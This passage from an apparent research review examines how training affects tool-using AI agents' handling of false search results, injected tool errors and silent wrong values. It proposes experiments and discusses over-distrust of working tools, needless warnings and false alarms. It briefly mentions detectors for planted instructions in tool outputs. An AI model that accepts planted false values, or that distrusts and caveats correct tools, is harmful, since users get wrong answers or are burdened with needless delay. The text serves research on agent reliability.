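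The agents' rates should be compared with caution because they describe different sets of questions. Each rate covers only the questions that the agent answered correctly without false copies, which was 17% to 19% of questions for the untrained model and 26% to 29% after training. Accuracy with eight false copies roughly tripled after training, from 5.5% to 16.7%, but remained low. The trained agent followed the false claim more often when an unfamiliar language model had written it (38.8%) than when the model that wrote the training text had (19.0%). The TrustRAG filter, which needs no training, did better than EchoSpec with eight copies because it removes clusters of similar passages, but it did much worse with a single copy.

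*FALCA* (2026) provides less direct support for training agents to check. It adds a step that periodically challenges the agent's current answer and looks for unmet conditions. Adding this step raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five search benchmarks from 51.8 to 55.5, and training the model for the step raised it to 64.7. These scores measure overall search success, so they don't show how often the agent accepts a false value.

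### Possible reasons for the small gains

Too little training is the most obvious explanation for the small gains on FreshQA. Yang and colleagues used only 327 DPO pairs, while the DPO experiment in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), a study of how models learn to base answers on supplied text, used 4,500. Yang and colleagues' GRPO training produced about 3,600 answers, compared with 28,800 attempts in EchoSpec's second stage. They limit their conclusion to the scales they tested. But more training isn't enough by itself, since EchoSpec's reinforcement learning failed without the first stage. Repeating the DPO training with 1,000 and then 5,000 pairs would show whether adoption keeps falling.

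The synthetic search results may also differ too much from real ones. A model could learn to reject the false passages in its training data and still accept false claims on an edited page from a real website. EchoSpec's weaker result on text from an unfamiliar generator makes this plausible. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 questions with synthetic results for development but don't report adoption rates on them. If adoption fell sharply on such questions but not on FreshQA, the difference between synthetic and real results would be the likely cause. If it didn't fall on either, the training would have failed to teach resistance at all.

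The model can't check the answers to some questions. Without search, Qwen3-30B answered only 42.3% of the FreshQA questions correctly, and a second search couldn't supply the missing answers. The prompts also worked better when the model was more likely to know the answer. COMPARE lowered average adoption from 72.6% to 60.0% on facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% on facts that change quickly.

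But this limit can't explain most of the shortfall. In the main evaluation, Qwen could answer 42.3% of the questions by itself, and it adopted the wrong value on 75.2% of those. Training that fixed only those cases would have lowered its adoption by about 32 points (0.423 × 0.752), and the equivalent figures are 28 points for GPT-OSS and 27 for Gemma. The best recipe lowered adoption by only 6 points. Reporting the override rate after training would show whether the models improved at all on questions they could answer by themselves.

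Access to better evidence is not always enough either. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted the tool outputs that data-analysis agents received. Ordinary retries helped when only one output was wrong, but when the corruption was repeated, agents sometimes checked the value and still adopted the wrong answer.

The GRPO reward may also have encouraged the model to trust the tool. Half of the training prompts contained correct results, and one in eight contained only a plausible wrong answer. The rest had conspicuous errors or a mixture in which four of the five results were right. A plausible and consistent set of results was therefore correct about 80% of the time. When such results contradict the model's memory, following memory earns more reward only if the memory is right more than 80% of the time. For most questions on which the model is unsure, accepting the results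 earns more.

Two other studies also found that rewarding correct answers can increase trust in sources. In the *EchoSpec* experiments, this reward made agents more likely to follow a false claim when it appeared in eight copies, but less likely when it appeared only once. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested a fact-checking agent by swapping the labels that marked its sources as reliable or unreliable, without changing the evidence. After GRPO training, the swap changed the agent's verdict 44% more often than before, while its accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points.

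But the reward can't be the only cause, because DPO directly favours resistance and still achieved little. In EchoSpec, removing the penalty for wrong answers hardly changed how often the agent followed eight false copies (29.3%). A researcher could test the effect of the GRPO reward by raising the share of plausible wrong results in training from one in eight to one in two and keeping everything else the same.

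The source of the examples may also matter, since imitating resistance lowered adoption only in Qwen3-30B, the model that had produced the resistant runs. Qwen's correct rejection of a result may depend on a fact that GPT-OSS hasn't learned, so that training on the run teaches GPT-OSS only to contradict its sources. Having each model produce its own resistance examples would test this. EchoSpec gives a reason for doubt, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on runs from a model of its own size still followed eight false copies 51.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% when a larger model supplied the runs.

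The two main experiments differ in their questions, models, amount of training, rewards and access to the truth, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A more informative experiment would keep the FreshQA questions and the original recipes but let agents find a true source if they search again with a different query, both in training and in testing. If agents then adopted false results much less often, the missing evidence would be the main reason for the small gains. If they didn't, the next step would be to add EchoSpec's first stage and test whether agents must be shown how to keep searching after a false result before rewards can reinforce that behavior.

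## Testing transfer to unseen fault types

A deployed agent will encounter faults that weren't in its training data, so a high score on familiar faults is weak evidence of how well it will handle new ones. Researchers often claim that their agents generalize, but they test this in very different ways. Some combine new questions with the faults used in training, while others use faults the agent has never encountered.

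### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose an agent trains on order totals with a calculator that sometimes returns "request timed out". A test can depart from this training in four ways:

| Kind of novelty | Example | How to hold it out |
|---|---|---|
| New task | The calculator times out on a different order | Divide the orders before adding faults, so that the correct and faulty versions of an order stay together |
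| New tool | A currency service times out | Keep a whole domain, such as finance, out of training |
| New fault of a known family | The calculator returns a server error | Keep that type of error out of training |
| New fault family | The calculator returns 480 instead of 408 | Keep all silent faults out of training |

Tasks are the easiest thing to hold out, but comparing labels isn't enough to show that the test tasks are new. Zhou and colleagues confirm that their training and test sets share no example IDs, which rules out exact copies from the same source but not close paraphrases.

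A new tool must differ from the training tools in more than its name. *Toolcompass* (2026), a study of how agents learn to use unfamiliar tools, uses entirely separate tools for training and testing and takes the test tools from other domains, though they may do similar jobs. After GRPO training, the model's internal representations of tool calls grouped mainly by application rather than function. Habits learned with one application's tools may therefore fail to transfer to similar tools elsewhere, which is a good reason to hold out whole domains.

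A researcher could call almost any two faults related or unrelated, so fault families need a definition. It is useful to group faults by the evidence that exposes them. An explicit error is visible in the tool's return, while a wrong total can be found by arithmetic, a missing list item by comparison with an earlier copy, and an outdated price by checking a second source. Kraishan's results support treating explicit errors as one family for detection, since agents noticed three different kinds at almost the same rate. The right recovery varies more within that family, because an agent should retry after a timeout but usually stop after a refused login.

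Most published tests fall near the easy end of this scale:

| Training | Test | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent: user and tool noise | Much the same noise | New task at most |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues: nine faults in shop tasks | The same faults in other shop tasks | New task |
| Chen, Nguyen and colleagues: nine faults in shop tasks | The same faults in airline tasks | New tool |
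| Vuddanti and colleagues: injected errors | The same kinds of error in unseen tools | New tool |
| Vuddanti and colleagues: injected errors | Errors missing from the recovery dictionary | New fault of a known family |
| EchoSpec: false claims written by one language model | False claims written by another | New fault of a known family |
| Zhou and colleagues: typos, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions | Timeouts and other run-time errors | New fault family |

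*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) does not clearly test transfer to unseen fault types. Its method inserts an anomaly, such as a redirected tool or a deprecated value, into a successful trajectory and trains the model to correct its course. An automatic process generates these anomalies without information about the test variations. This prevents anyone from tailoring the training to the test, but the two sets could still share fault types by coincidence unless the test's fault types are deliberately excluded from training.

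### Known faults in new tools

Even a change of tools can remove much of the benefit. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained their agent on shop tasks and tested it on airline bookings and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, using the same fault injection. Without run-time guidance, training added 6.3 points on new shop tasks under faults, but only 2.7 on the airline tasks and 1.5 (three tasks out of 200) on the leaderboard. When the agent also received guidance written for the new domain, the gains grew to 9.0 points on the airline tasks and 5.0 on the leaderboard. Knowing which tools can replace one another seems to matter a great deal, and an agent can't learn this about airline tools from shop tasks.

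PALADIN's most prominent generalization claim also concerns new tools. Vuddanti and colleagues report that their agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance when using tools they hadn't trained on. That figure is the ratio of two recovery rates that the paper doesn't give. For example, an agent that recovered from 89.7% of failures with familiar tools would recover from about 85% with unfamiliar ones. The test used the same simulator and classes of error as training, so it measures transfer to new tools and provides no evidence about new faults.

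Most of the remaining errors involved logging in or paging through long lists of results, which work differently from one service to the next. Repairing malformed output transferred well, probably because a broken record looks much the same whichever tool returns it.

A separate *generalization set* does test new faults. Vuddanti and colleagues built it from unused ToolBench questions and injected errors that weren't in PALADIN's recovery dictionary. They don't list these errors, but an evaluation example elsewhere in the paper shows how close a new error can be to an old one. In that example, an outside service the tool depends on is temporarily unavailable, and the agent should wait and retry, the same response the dictionary gives for an overloaded server. Such a test measures at most transfer to a new fault of a known family. The agent could also pass it by looking up the nearest dictionary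 entry, without having learned anything general.

The reported numbers also give little support to the claim that PALADIN's recovery skills extend to unseen failures. The recovery rates for never-seen errors, from 79.8% for Llama to 96.1% for AM-Thinking, match the main PaladinEval results to a tenth of a point for all four models. Two different tests are unlikely to agree so closely, so the text probably repeats the main results.

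### From misleading descriptions to run-time errors

Zhou and colleagues test their training method, ToolRL-DR, on faults that differ more from the ones it was trained on. Their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, alters 199 single-request tasks in 22 ways. Sixteen alterations affect what the agent reads before it acts. They include typos in the request, reworded descriptions, extra tools with the same name, and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed. The other six are run-time errors, such as a timeout or a refused login.

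Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 4,000 examples that contained only the first sixteen kinds of alteration. They left out run-time errors so that any improvement on them would be evidence of transfer. They altered every example for one version, DR-Full, and about half for another, DR-Mixed.

In the run-time test, a program intercepts the agent's first tool call and returns a fixed error message. The agent then gets one more turn and passes if it makes the correct call. The middle column below averages the six errors:

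| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | No errors | Run-time errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| SFT on ordinary examples | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 |
| GRPO on ordinary examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| DR-Mixed | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |
| DR-Full | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

For their main claim, Zhou and colleagues compare DR-Full with GRPO on ordinary examples. The drop shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points, so they say their method closed about 27% of the gap without training on any run-time errors.

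The untrained model's drop was 23.7 points, almost the same as DR-Full's. Ordinary GRPO training increased the drop by about 8 points, and varied training avoided that increase. By this measure, ToolRL-DR made the model hardly more robust than it was before any tool training.

Absolute accuracy is more favourable to DR-Full. Under run-time errors, it passed 41.2% of the trials, while the untrained model passed 37.1%. But DR-Full was also 3.5 points better when nothing went wrong, so most of its 4.1-point lead may reflect better tool use in general. Zhou and colleagues test statistical significance only against the model trained on ordinary examples, not against the untrained one.

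Two other models in the benchmark also handled run-time errors slightly worse after GRPO on ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 36.8% to 32.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B from 34.3% to 33.2%, although both improved on tasks without errors. Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage, and the resulting model almost never recovered from errors, probably because it had learned to imitate examples in which a working tool never needs a second call. An untrained control is therefore essential, because without one, a method that only preserves a model's existing robustness can appear to increase it.

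The results for each error show where varied training did more than prevent damage:

| Error | Untrained | GRPO on ordinary examples | DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Too many requests | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Refused login | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Malformed output | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Changed format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

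DR-Full only matched the untrained model on timeouts and excess requests. It did 5 to 9.5 points better on server errors, malformed output and changed formats, though each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points.

A better score also doesn't always mean better behaviour. After a refused login, the agent passes by repeating the call, even though the message gives invalid or expired credentials as the cause. For an invalid key, PALADIN's dictionary recommends stopping and reporting the problem instead.

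Differences between training runs could account for part of the improvement. DR-Full is a single run, and the model trained on ordinary examples is a public version released by another team. Other models in the benchmark suggest how much accuracy can shift without deliberate variation in the training data. Under run-time errors, the MUA-RL models, which learned from conversations with simulated users, scored 6.9 points above the corresponding Qwen3 model at 8 billion parameters, 7.2 below at 14 billion, and 8.9 above at 32 billion. DR-Full's lead over ordinary GRPO is also 8.9 points. DR-Mixed did about as well as DR-Full, which makes pure chance less likely, but repeated runs of both recipes would settle the question.

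### Persistent retrying

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. In their view, an agent that trains on confusing requests and tool lists becomes less likely to give up after an error.

In one example, a user asked for an account balance and supplied the token needed to look it up. When the call timed out, the agent trained on ordinary examples gave up. It mentioned a problem and asked for the token again, although repeating the same call would have worked.

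To test the explanation, they sorted the failures under run-time errors by whether the agent made a wrong call or no call at all. The shares of each kind are percentages of a shrinking total, so the counts are easier to interpret:

| | GRPO on ordinary examples | DR-Full |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,194 | 1,194 |
| No call | 380 (47.0% of failures) | 240 (34.2% of failures) |
| Wrong call | 428 (53.0% of failures) | 462 (65.8% of failures) |
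| Correct call | 386 | 492 |

DR-Full left out the call 140 fewer times, making 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. This fits the explanation well, since an agent that retries more often should make more of both. Many of the wrong calls may be unrelated to the errors, because both models fail about 36% of the tasks even when every tool works. That rate would account for about 430 of the 1,194 trials.

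The evidence is still indirect because a response counts as "no call" whenever the scoring program can't find a readable call in it, so better formatting could also reduce the number of these responses. A more direct test would check, task by task, whether the trials that DR-Full rescued were ones in which the other model had given up.

Software could also supply this persistence without any training, by automatically repeating the failed call. The error occurs only once, and the agent's first call is the same with or without it, so each model would return to the score it gets without errors, which is 63.8% for ordinary GRPO and 64.3% for DR-Full. That is a much larger gain than ToolRL-DR achieved.

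Persistence helps less when the fault lasts. Zhou and colleagues repeated the timeout test with an error that could recur up to three times, and recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They ran this test on the model trained on ordinary examples, so it doesn't show whether DR-Full's extra persistence would continue through several failures.

Retrying doesn't help when a calculator keeps returning 480 instead of 408. No error message prompts the agent to retry, and a working calculator would also return the same number twice, so repeating the call doesn't reveal the fault.

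The second call can even mislead the agent. Suppose that 10% of first returns are wrong, and that half of these faults disappear on the next call. Two matching returns rule out a momentary fault but not a lasting one, so the probability of an error falls from 10% to about 5.3%:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) = 0.053

The agent is right to be more confident on average. But in the remaining cases, it now has stronger reasons to trust a wrong number, and a third or fourth call would add no information. It needs a different kind of check, such as its own arithmetic or an independent source. AgentRobustBench doesn't test for this, though Zhou and colleagues list tools that return plausible but incorrect data as one of the problems for future versions.

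### Misleading tool descriptions as a second hold-out

Zhou and colleagues ran another transfer test that is better designed but receives less attention. The held-out problem is misleading information about tools. For example, a user might ask for a low-cost option when two similar tools are available. The tool with "Budget" in its name has the higher price in its description, but models tend to choose it because of its name.

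They trained one model on altered requests and duplicate tools only, and another on a mixture that also included misleading information. Both models had 1,881 distinct examples and the same number of training steps. The test had 696 cases:

| Training | Accuracy with misleading information |
|---|---|
| None | 16.2% |
| Ordinary examples | 18.8% |
| Altered requests and duplicate tools | 23.0% |
| The same, plus misleading information | 30.3% |

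Training on the other alterations raised accuracy by 4.2 points over ordinary training (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), and training directly on the problem raised it by 11.5. About 37% of the direct gain therefore transferred:

transfer share = (23.0 − 18.8) / (30.3 − 18.8) = 0.37

This calculation depends on the last row of the table, which shows how much the model could gain from direct practice. The run-time test did not include a model trained on run-time errors, so its 8.9-point gain could be most of what is achievable or only a small part of it.

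This result still isn't evidence about faulty tool returns, because the agent makes its choice before any tool returns anything. Duplicate tools and misleading descriptions are also fairly close problems, since both require the agent to choose between similar options by reading the details.

### The missing test

The most useful experiment for preventing silent errors would train an agent on explicit errors and test it on wrong values, or train it on one silent fault and test it on another. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues use nine faults, including both explicit errors and silent faults, but all nine appear in training. EchoSpec's test on text from an unfamiliar language model comes closest, but it changes only the wording of the false claim. Similarly, the FreshQA experiment shifts from synthetic to real search results, but the fault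 in both is a false search result.

Training on some fault types could make an agent better or worse at handling unseen ones. An agent that has seen many tools fail might learn that tools are unreliable in general and become more willing to check them. But training only on explicit errors could make it worse at catching silent faults. Every value returned without an error message in such a training set is correct, so the agent could learn to trust all such values. It would then handle timeouts well but accept a wrong value such as 480 more readily than before.

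Transfer between silent faults seems more plausible when both require the same check. Practice with a calculator that multiplies its results by 1.2 might help with one that swaps two digits, because recalculating exposes both. That practice seems less likely to help with an outdated price, which the agent can't check by recalculating.

### A hold-out matrix

To answer the question, a researcher could train separate copies of one model on different fault families and test every copy on all of them. Each row below is a training condition and each column a test:

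| Faults in training | Correct returns | Explicit errors | Wrong numbers | Missing items | Outdated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Explicit errors | False alarms | Direct gain | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| Wrong numbers | False alarms | Transfer | Direct gain | Transfer | Transfer |
| Missing items | False alarms | Transfer | Transfer | Direct gain | Transfer |
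| Outdated values | False alarms | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer | Direct gain |

The top row shows a model trained for the same number of steps with working tools, since ordinary training alone can change how an agent handles errors. The untrained model should also take all five tests. Every copy should train on the same tasks, with the same share of correct returns, and the test should use new tasks. The researcher should hold out one fault from each family, such as swapped digits from the wrong-number family, to separate transfer within a family from transfer between families.

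The researcher can then compute the transfer share for each cell by dividing the gain from training on another family by the direct gain. This ratio is meaningless if direct training barely works, as in the FreshQA experiment, where most changes in adoption were indistinguishable from zero. The researcher should then report the differences themselves, because the ratio would only divide one tiny difference by another.

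Persistence is one of two features of the faults that need to match across the columns. If wrong numbers disappear on the second call but outdated values remain, an agent that repeats every call will seem to have learned to detect wrong numbers. Half of the faults in each family should therefore last for the whole task.

The other is the evidence available to the agent. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines the validity of fault-injection tests, points out that later tool calls may contradict an injected error in time to help, only after it has influenced the agent's actions, or never. Two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent had a chance to discover the truth. Every fault in the matrix should be about equally easy for the agent to check, for example with one further call to an independent tool. The researcher should also record whether the agent saw the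 contradicting evidence before it answered. Otherwise, low transfer to outdated values might mean only that outdated values were harder to check.

Each test should measure both how often the agent detects faults and what share of wrong values reach its final answer. With 199 tasks, as in AgentRobustBench, the margin of error on a single percentage is about 7 points, which is too wide to detect most of the effects reported so far. Halving that margin would take about 800 tasks.

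The experiment would be manageable with a small model. Each ToolRL-DR run took about 9.3 hours on one workstation with two graphics processors. At that speed, three runs for each of the five training conditions would take about 140 hours, or just under six days, although live tools would slow training.

A researcher with a smaller budget could start with the first two rows, comparing a model trained on explicit errors with one trained on working tools. If the model trained on explicit errors passes on more wrong numbers, developers who train their agents only on error messages may be making silent faults more dangerous.

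## How training affects trust in correct tools

Fault training can overcorrect and make an agent doubt tools that work. As the agent learns to recognise faulty returns, it also learns how common they are. Training environments contain far more faults than most real services do, so the agent may overestimate how often its tools fail when it starts work.

### How the fault rate in training carries over

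Suppose the calculator returns a total that looks slightly high, and that a faulty calculator is four times as likely to return such a total as a working one. The chance of a fault then depends on how common faults were to begin with:

odds of a fault = odds before seeing the total × 4

If half of returns in training are faulty, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 1 and rise to 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If 1% of returns are faulty in real use, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 4 to 99, or about 4%. An agent that still acts on the fault rate from training will treat the total as probably wrong when it is very likely right.

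The agent doesn't do this calculation, but reinforcement learning favours agents that behave as if they did. With the earlier reward, which doesn't penalize false alarms (L = g = 1 and c = 0), reporting a fault increases the expected reward whenever the chance of a fault is above 33%. If half of the returns are faulty, this includes some totals that a working calculator is more likely to produce than a faulty one. If 1% are faulty, reporting increases the expected reward only when a faulty calculator is at least about 50 times as likely as a working one to produce the total.

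The effect is large for an agent that can barely tell wrong values from correct ones. Kraishan's detection rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.84 for silent faults. Under the bell-curve assumption behind that estimate, an agent with that sensitivity would get the most reward in the half-faulty environment by reporting 89% of wrong values and 66% of correct ones. In the 1% environment, it would get the most reward by reporting almost nothing.

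The relevant rate is the share of returns that are faulty, which can be much lower than the share of episodes with a fault. If half of the episodes contain one fault among nine returns, only one return in 18 is faulty, and the chance that the slightly high total is a fault is 19% instead of 80%. Limiting the number of faults per episode therefore reduces the risk that the agent becomes suspicious of tools in general, unless the faults all fall on the same tool.

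### How many alarms are real

When an agent distrusts a correct tool, the user gets a false alarm. If 100 of 10,000 runs contained a silent fault, agents with the same alarm rates as Kraishan's, which had no special fault training, would raise 59 justified alarms and 2,653 false ones. Users would soon learn to ignore them all.

The next table keeps detection at 58.8% and varies how common faults are:

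| Runs with a silent fault | Alarms that are real, at 26.8% false distrust | False-distrust rate at which half would be real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 58.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.59% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

If faults occurred in 1% of runs, false distrust would have to fall from 26.8% to about 0.6%, a factor of 45. The required reduction would be somewhat smaller if some of Kraishan's false alarms were reactions to genuine errors. Better detection would help little, because even an agent that caught every fault would need a false-distrust rate of about 1%.

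The agent has to get better at telling correct values from wrong ones, because making it more cautious about raising alarms isn't enough. If d′ stayed at 0.84, a threshold strict enough to keep false distrust at 0.6% would catch only about 5% of silent faults, and about 7% of the alarms would be real.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the agent responds. A false-alarm rate of 27% wastes a little time if the agent quietly repeats a multiplication, but it would make the agent unusable if each alarm stopped the order and asked the customer to confirm the total.

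False alarms also add up when a task involves many tool outputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for detectors, which are separate programs that scan tool outputs for planted instructions. Two detectors flagged about 30% of the harmless outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, which would have stopped 69% and 60% of tasks. Another flagged 0.9% of outputs and would have stopped 3.1% of tasks. One of the detectors with the 30% rate flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, so a low false-alarm rate on ordinary text does not reliably predict a low rate on tool outputs. These detectors aren't trained agents, but developers should likewise measure how often an agent wrongly distrusts the tools it will use.

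### What training cost on clean tasks

Most studies of fault training report accuracy with correct tools instead of false distrust. The changes in accuracy vary widely. Rows with three figures list Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, in that order.

| Training | Share of training examples with faults | Compared with | Change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR-Full | All | Ordinary GRPO | +0.5 |
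| ToolRL-DR-Mixed | About half | Ordinary GRPO | +2.0 |
| NoisyAgent, Delivery tasks | At most half | Training without noise | +1.0 |
| NoisyAgent, noise in every rollout | All | Training without noise | −6.5 |
| SFT | None | Untrained | −1.2, −11.0, −7.2 |
| SFT with resistance examples | A quarter | Untrained | −2.2, −8.9, −3.6 |
| DPO | All | Untrained | −1.7, −0.7, −0.2 |
| GRPO on search results | Half | Untrained | −0.7, +0.2, 0.0 |

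The share of faulty examples doesn't explain which methods lost accuracy. ToolRL-DR-Full and DPO used only faulty examples and lost little or no accuracy, while SFT without faulty examples lost up to 11 points. When Yang and colleagues added examples of resisting wrong results to SFT, two of the three models lost less accuracy. Faults therefore can't be the main cause of the SFT losses. The main cause may be imitating another model's writing, since a Qwen model wrote the examples and Qwen3-30B lost the least.

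The ToolRL-DR result is also uncertain. The scores of 64.3% and 63.8% differ by one task out of 199, but each has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so a real loss of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

A more promising explanation is that the two studies differed in whether the agent could always succeed by acting correctly. Zhou and colleagues altered requests, tool lists and tool descriptions, but every example still had a correct call that a careful agent could find. They never corrupted a tool's return in training, so the agent had no reason to learn to distrust returns. Chen and colleagues added noise to every rollout and didn't guarantee that tasks stayed solvable, so some attempts may have failed whatever the agent did.

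Two results don't fit this explanation. In the trip-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues, each call failed independently, so a retry would usually have worked, yet a 10% failure rate still lowered clean scores. Clean accuracy hardly changed when Yang and colleagues used GRPO, even though most of the search results in three-quarters of their corrupted prompts lacked the right answer.

A simpler explanation for the second of these may be that the training barely changed the models. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. The lower-rate recipes mostly left both clean accuracy and the adoption of wrong values close to where they started, and any method that changes an agent so little will look safe on a clean test.

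On-policy distillation reduced clean accuracy much more (by 21 points with 10% corrupted contexts and 35 points with 80%), but the reason is just as hard to identify. Yang and colleagues didn't distil a model on correct results alone, so the 21-point loss could come from distillation itself. The 80% version also trained on twice as many contexts as the 10% version (1,200 against 599), so the additional loss may not be due to the faults either. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train copies of one model with faults in half or all of the episodes, give some copies solvable tasks and others unsolvable ones, and keep the learning rate and number of steps the same.

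Lower clean accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that an agent distrusts its tools. With noise in every rollout, NoisyAgent's clean score was still one point above the untrained model's, so the agent had failed to learn the task rather than lost trust it once had. After plain SFT, GPT-OSS lost 11 points of clean accuracy, but its rate of adopting wrong values rose by 12 points, whereas a suspicious agent would adopt fewer. Gemma-4-31B fits distrust better, because it used both correct and wrong search results less after plain SFT. It was still searching, since the wrong value reached it in 376 of 418 runs, up from 348.

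The clearest trade-off between resisting false claims and trusting correct ones in these experiments comes from a prompt in which Yang and colleagues told six models to compare a sub-agent's summaries with their own knowledge. For summaries of famous nineteenth-century novels, average adoption of false claims fell from 33.0% to 11.4%, but accuracy with correct summaries also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%. Knowing the material seems to have helped the models reject false claims, but it may also have made them too ready to replace correct ones.

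### Distrust that accuracy doesn't capture

An agent can distrust every correct return and still score 100%. Suppose the calculator correctly returns 408. The agent runs it again, multiplies the numbers by hand, looks up an invoice and then tells the customer that the order costs $408. The answer is right, but the customer has waited longer and the developer has paid for three unnecessary checks. Clean tests should therefore record more than accuracy:

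| Measure with correct tools | Behaviour it captures |
|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | Repeated calls and searches for a second source |
| Tokens per task | Long deliberation over correct values |
| Time to the final answer | Slow checks and pauses before retries |
| Share of answers with a warning | Needless doubts that reach the user |
| Share of tasks in which the agent calls the tool | Avoiding a tool that works |

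Chen and colleagues report two of these measures for the 8-billion-parameter model on shop tasks:

| | Trained without noise | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, noisy tasks | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| Tool calls, clean tasks | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Output tokens, noisy tasks | 2,180 | 4,248 |
| Output tokens, clean tasks | 1,982 | 3,923 |
| Reasoning tokens, clean tasks | 7,265 | 7,534 |

After training, the agent made slightly fewer calls on clean tasks, so it hadn't developed a habit of rechecking correct returns. But it wrote twice as much to the user, which raised the total text it generated on clean tasks by about 24%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the more detailed messages reduced the need for further tool calls. They don't count warnings, however, so the extra text may also include needless caveats that show distrust of correct tools.

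Extra tool calls are a good sign when the tool is wrong. Yang and colleagues found that nearly every untrained model called the code executor more often when its output was corrupted than when it was correct. Successful training should increase the number of calls an agent makes after wrong returns without increasing the number it makes after correct ones. Researchers need to report both numbers, because their ratio would not change if training doubled both.

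### Models that ignore correct tools

Some models distrust correct tools without being trained on tool faults. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems using Python code. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance between the origin and a curve. Its code returned the correct answer, 17, but its own reasoning gave 18, and it answered 18.

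Xu and colleagues used a language model to review more than 32,000 answers. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a conflict between the answering model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the answering model followed its own reasoning. In all 16 combinations of four models and four sets of problems, ignoring a correct tool result accounted for at least 15% of the errors. For a model that solves 55% of the problems, 15% of the errors is about 7% of all problems.

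This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, whose GPT models abandoned correct arithmetic for a wrong tool output about half the time, but the tasks differ. A single multiplication has one obvious calculation, whereas a model's code for a competition problem may solve the wrong problem even if Python runs it correctly. If a model's own code has often failed, some doubt about the result is reasonable. An agent can also both accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones, so a test that measures only one of these mistakes could make a change in overall trust look like an improvement.

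Their remedy, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, involves no training. When the model has written a piece of code, a program pauses it and computes a confidence score from the highest probability that the model gave to any token at each position:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the score is at least 0.96, the program inserts an instruction to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider the code or the reasoning. The score is a geometric mean, so it is sensitive to a single low-probability token. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.40, the score is 0.946 and the model is told to reconsider, whereas an ordinary average would be just above 0.96.

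The method raised average accuracy across five problem sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points in eight models. It also cut token use by 5% to 11% and time by 6% to 14% in the four models for which Xu and colleagues report these figures, because the models disputed correct results less often. Much of the gain for some of the smaller models came from the Minerva problems, where SimpleTIR-7B rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. On the other four sets, that model gained 1.1 to 3.3 points.

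Accuracy was stable for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. It fell at much lower thresholds, where the models trusted every result, and at much higher ones, where they trusted none.

The score depends on the model's confidence in its code, so it can't detect a broken interpreter. If the model confidently writes 12 * 34 and the tool returns 480 instead of 408, the program will instruct it to accept 480. The method could therefore make silent faults worse while reducing misplaced distrust. Xu and colleagues leave training the model itself to future work.

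### Steering an agent towards suspicion

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without altering its weights. Yang and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's activations after corrupted and after correct outputs from the code executor. They then added a multiple of this difference while the model worked on 100 new arithmetic problems. If the difference represented suspicion, adding more of it should make the model harder to fool. These are percentages of the 100 problems:

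| Model | Strength | Correct answers, correct tool | Wrong value adopted, corrupted tool | Correct answers, corrupted tool | No usable answer, corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 24 | 23 | 10 | 10 |
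| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 87 | 31 | 27 | 41 |

Steering at full strength disabled Qwen, so its 3% adoption rate for wrong values is not evidence of resistance. It solved only 10% of the problems with a working tool. With the corrupted tool, it gave no usable answer to 38 problems and a wrong answer other than the tool's to 57. At full strength, GPT-OSS adopted 15 fewer wrong values, but it failed to answer 18 more problems and solved one fewer.

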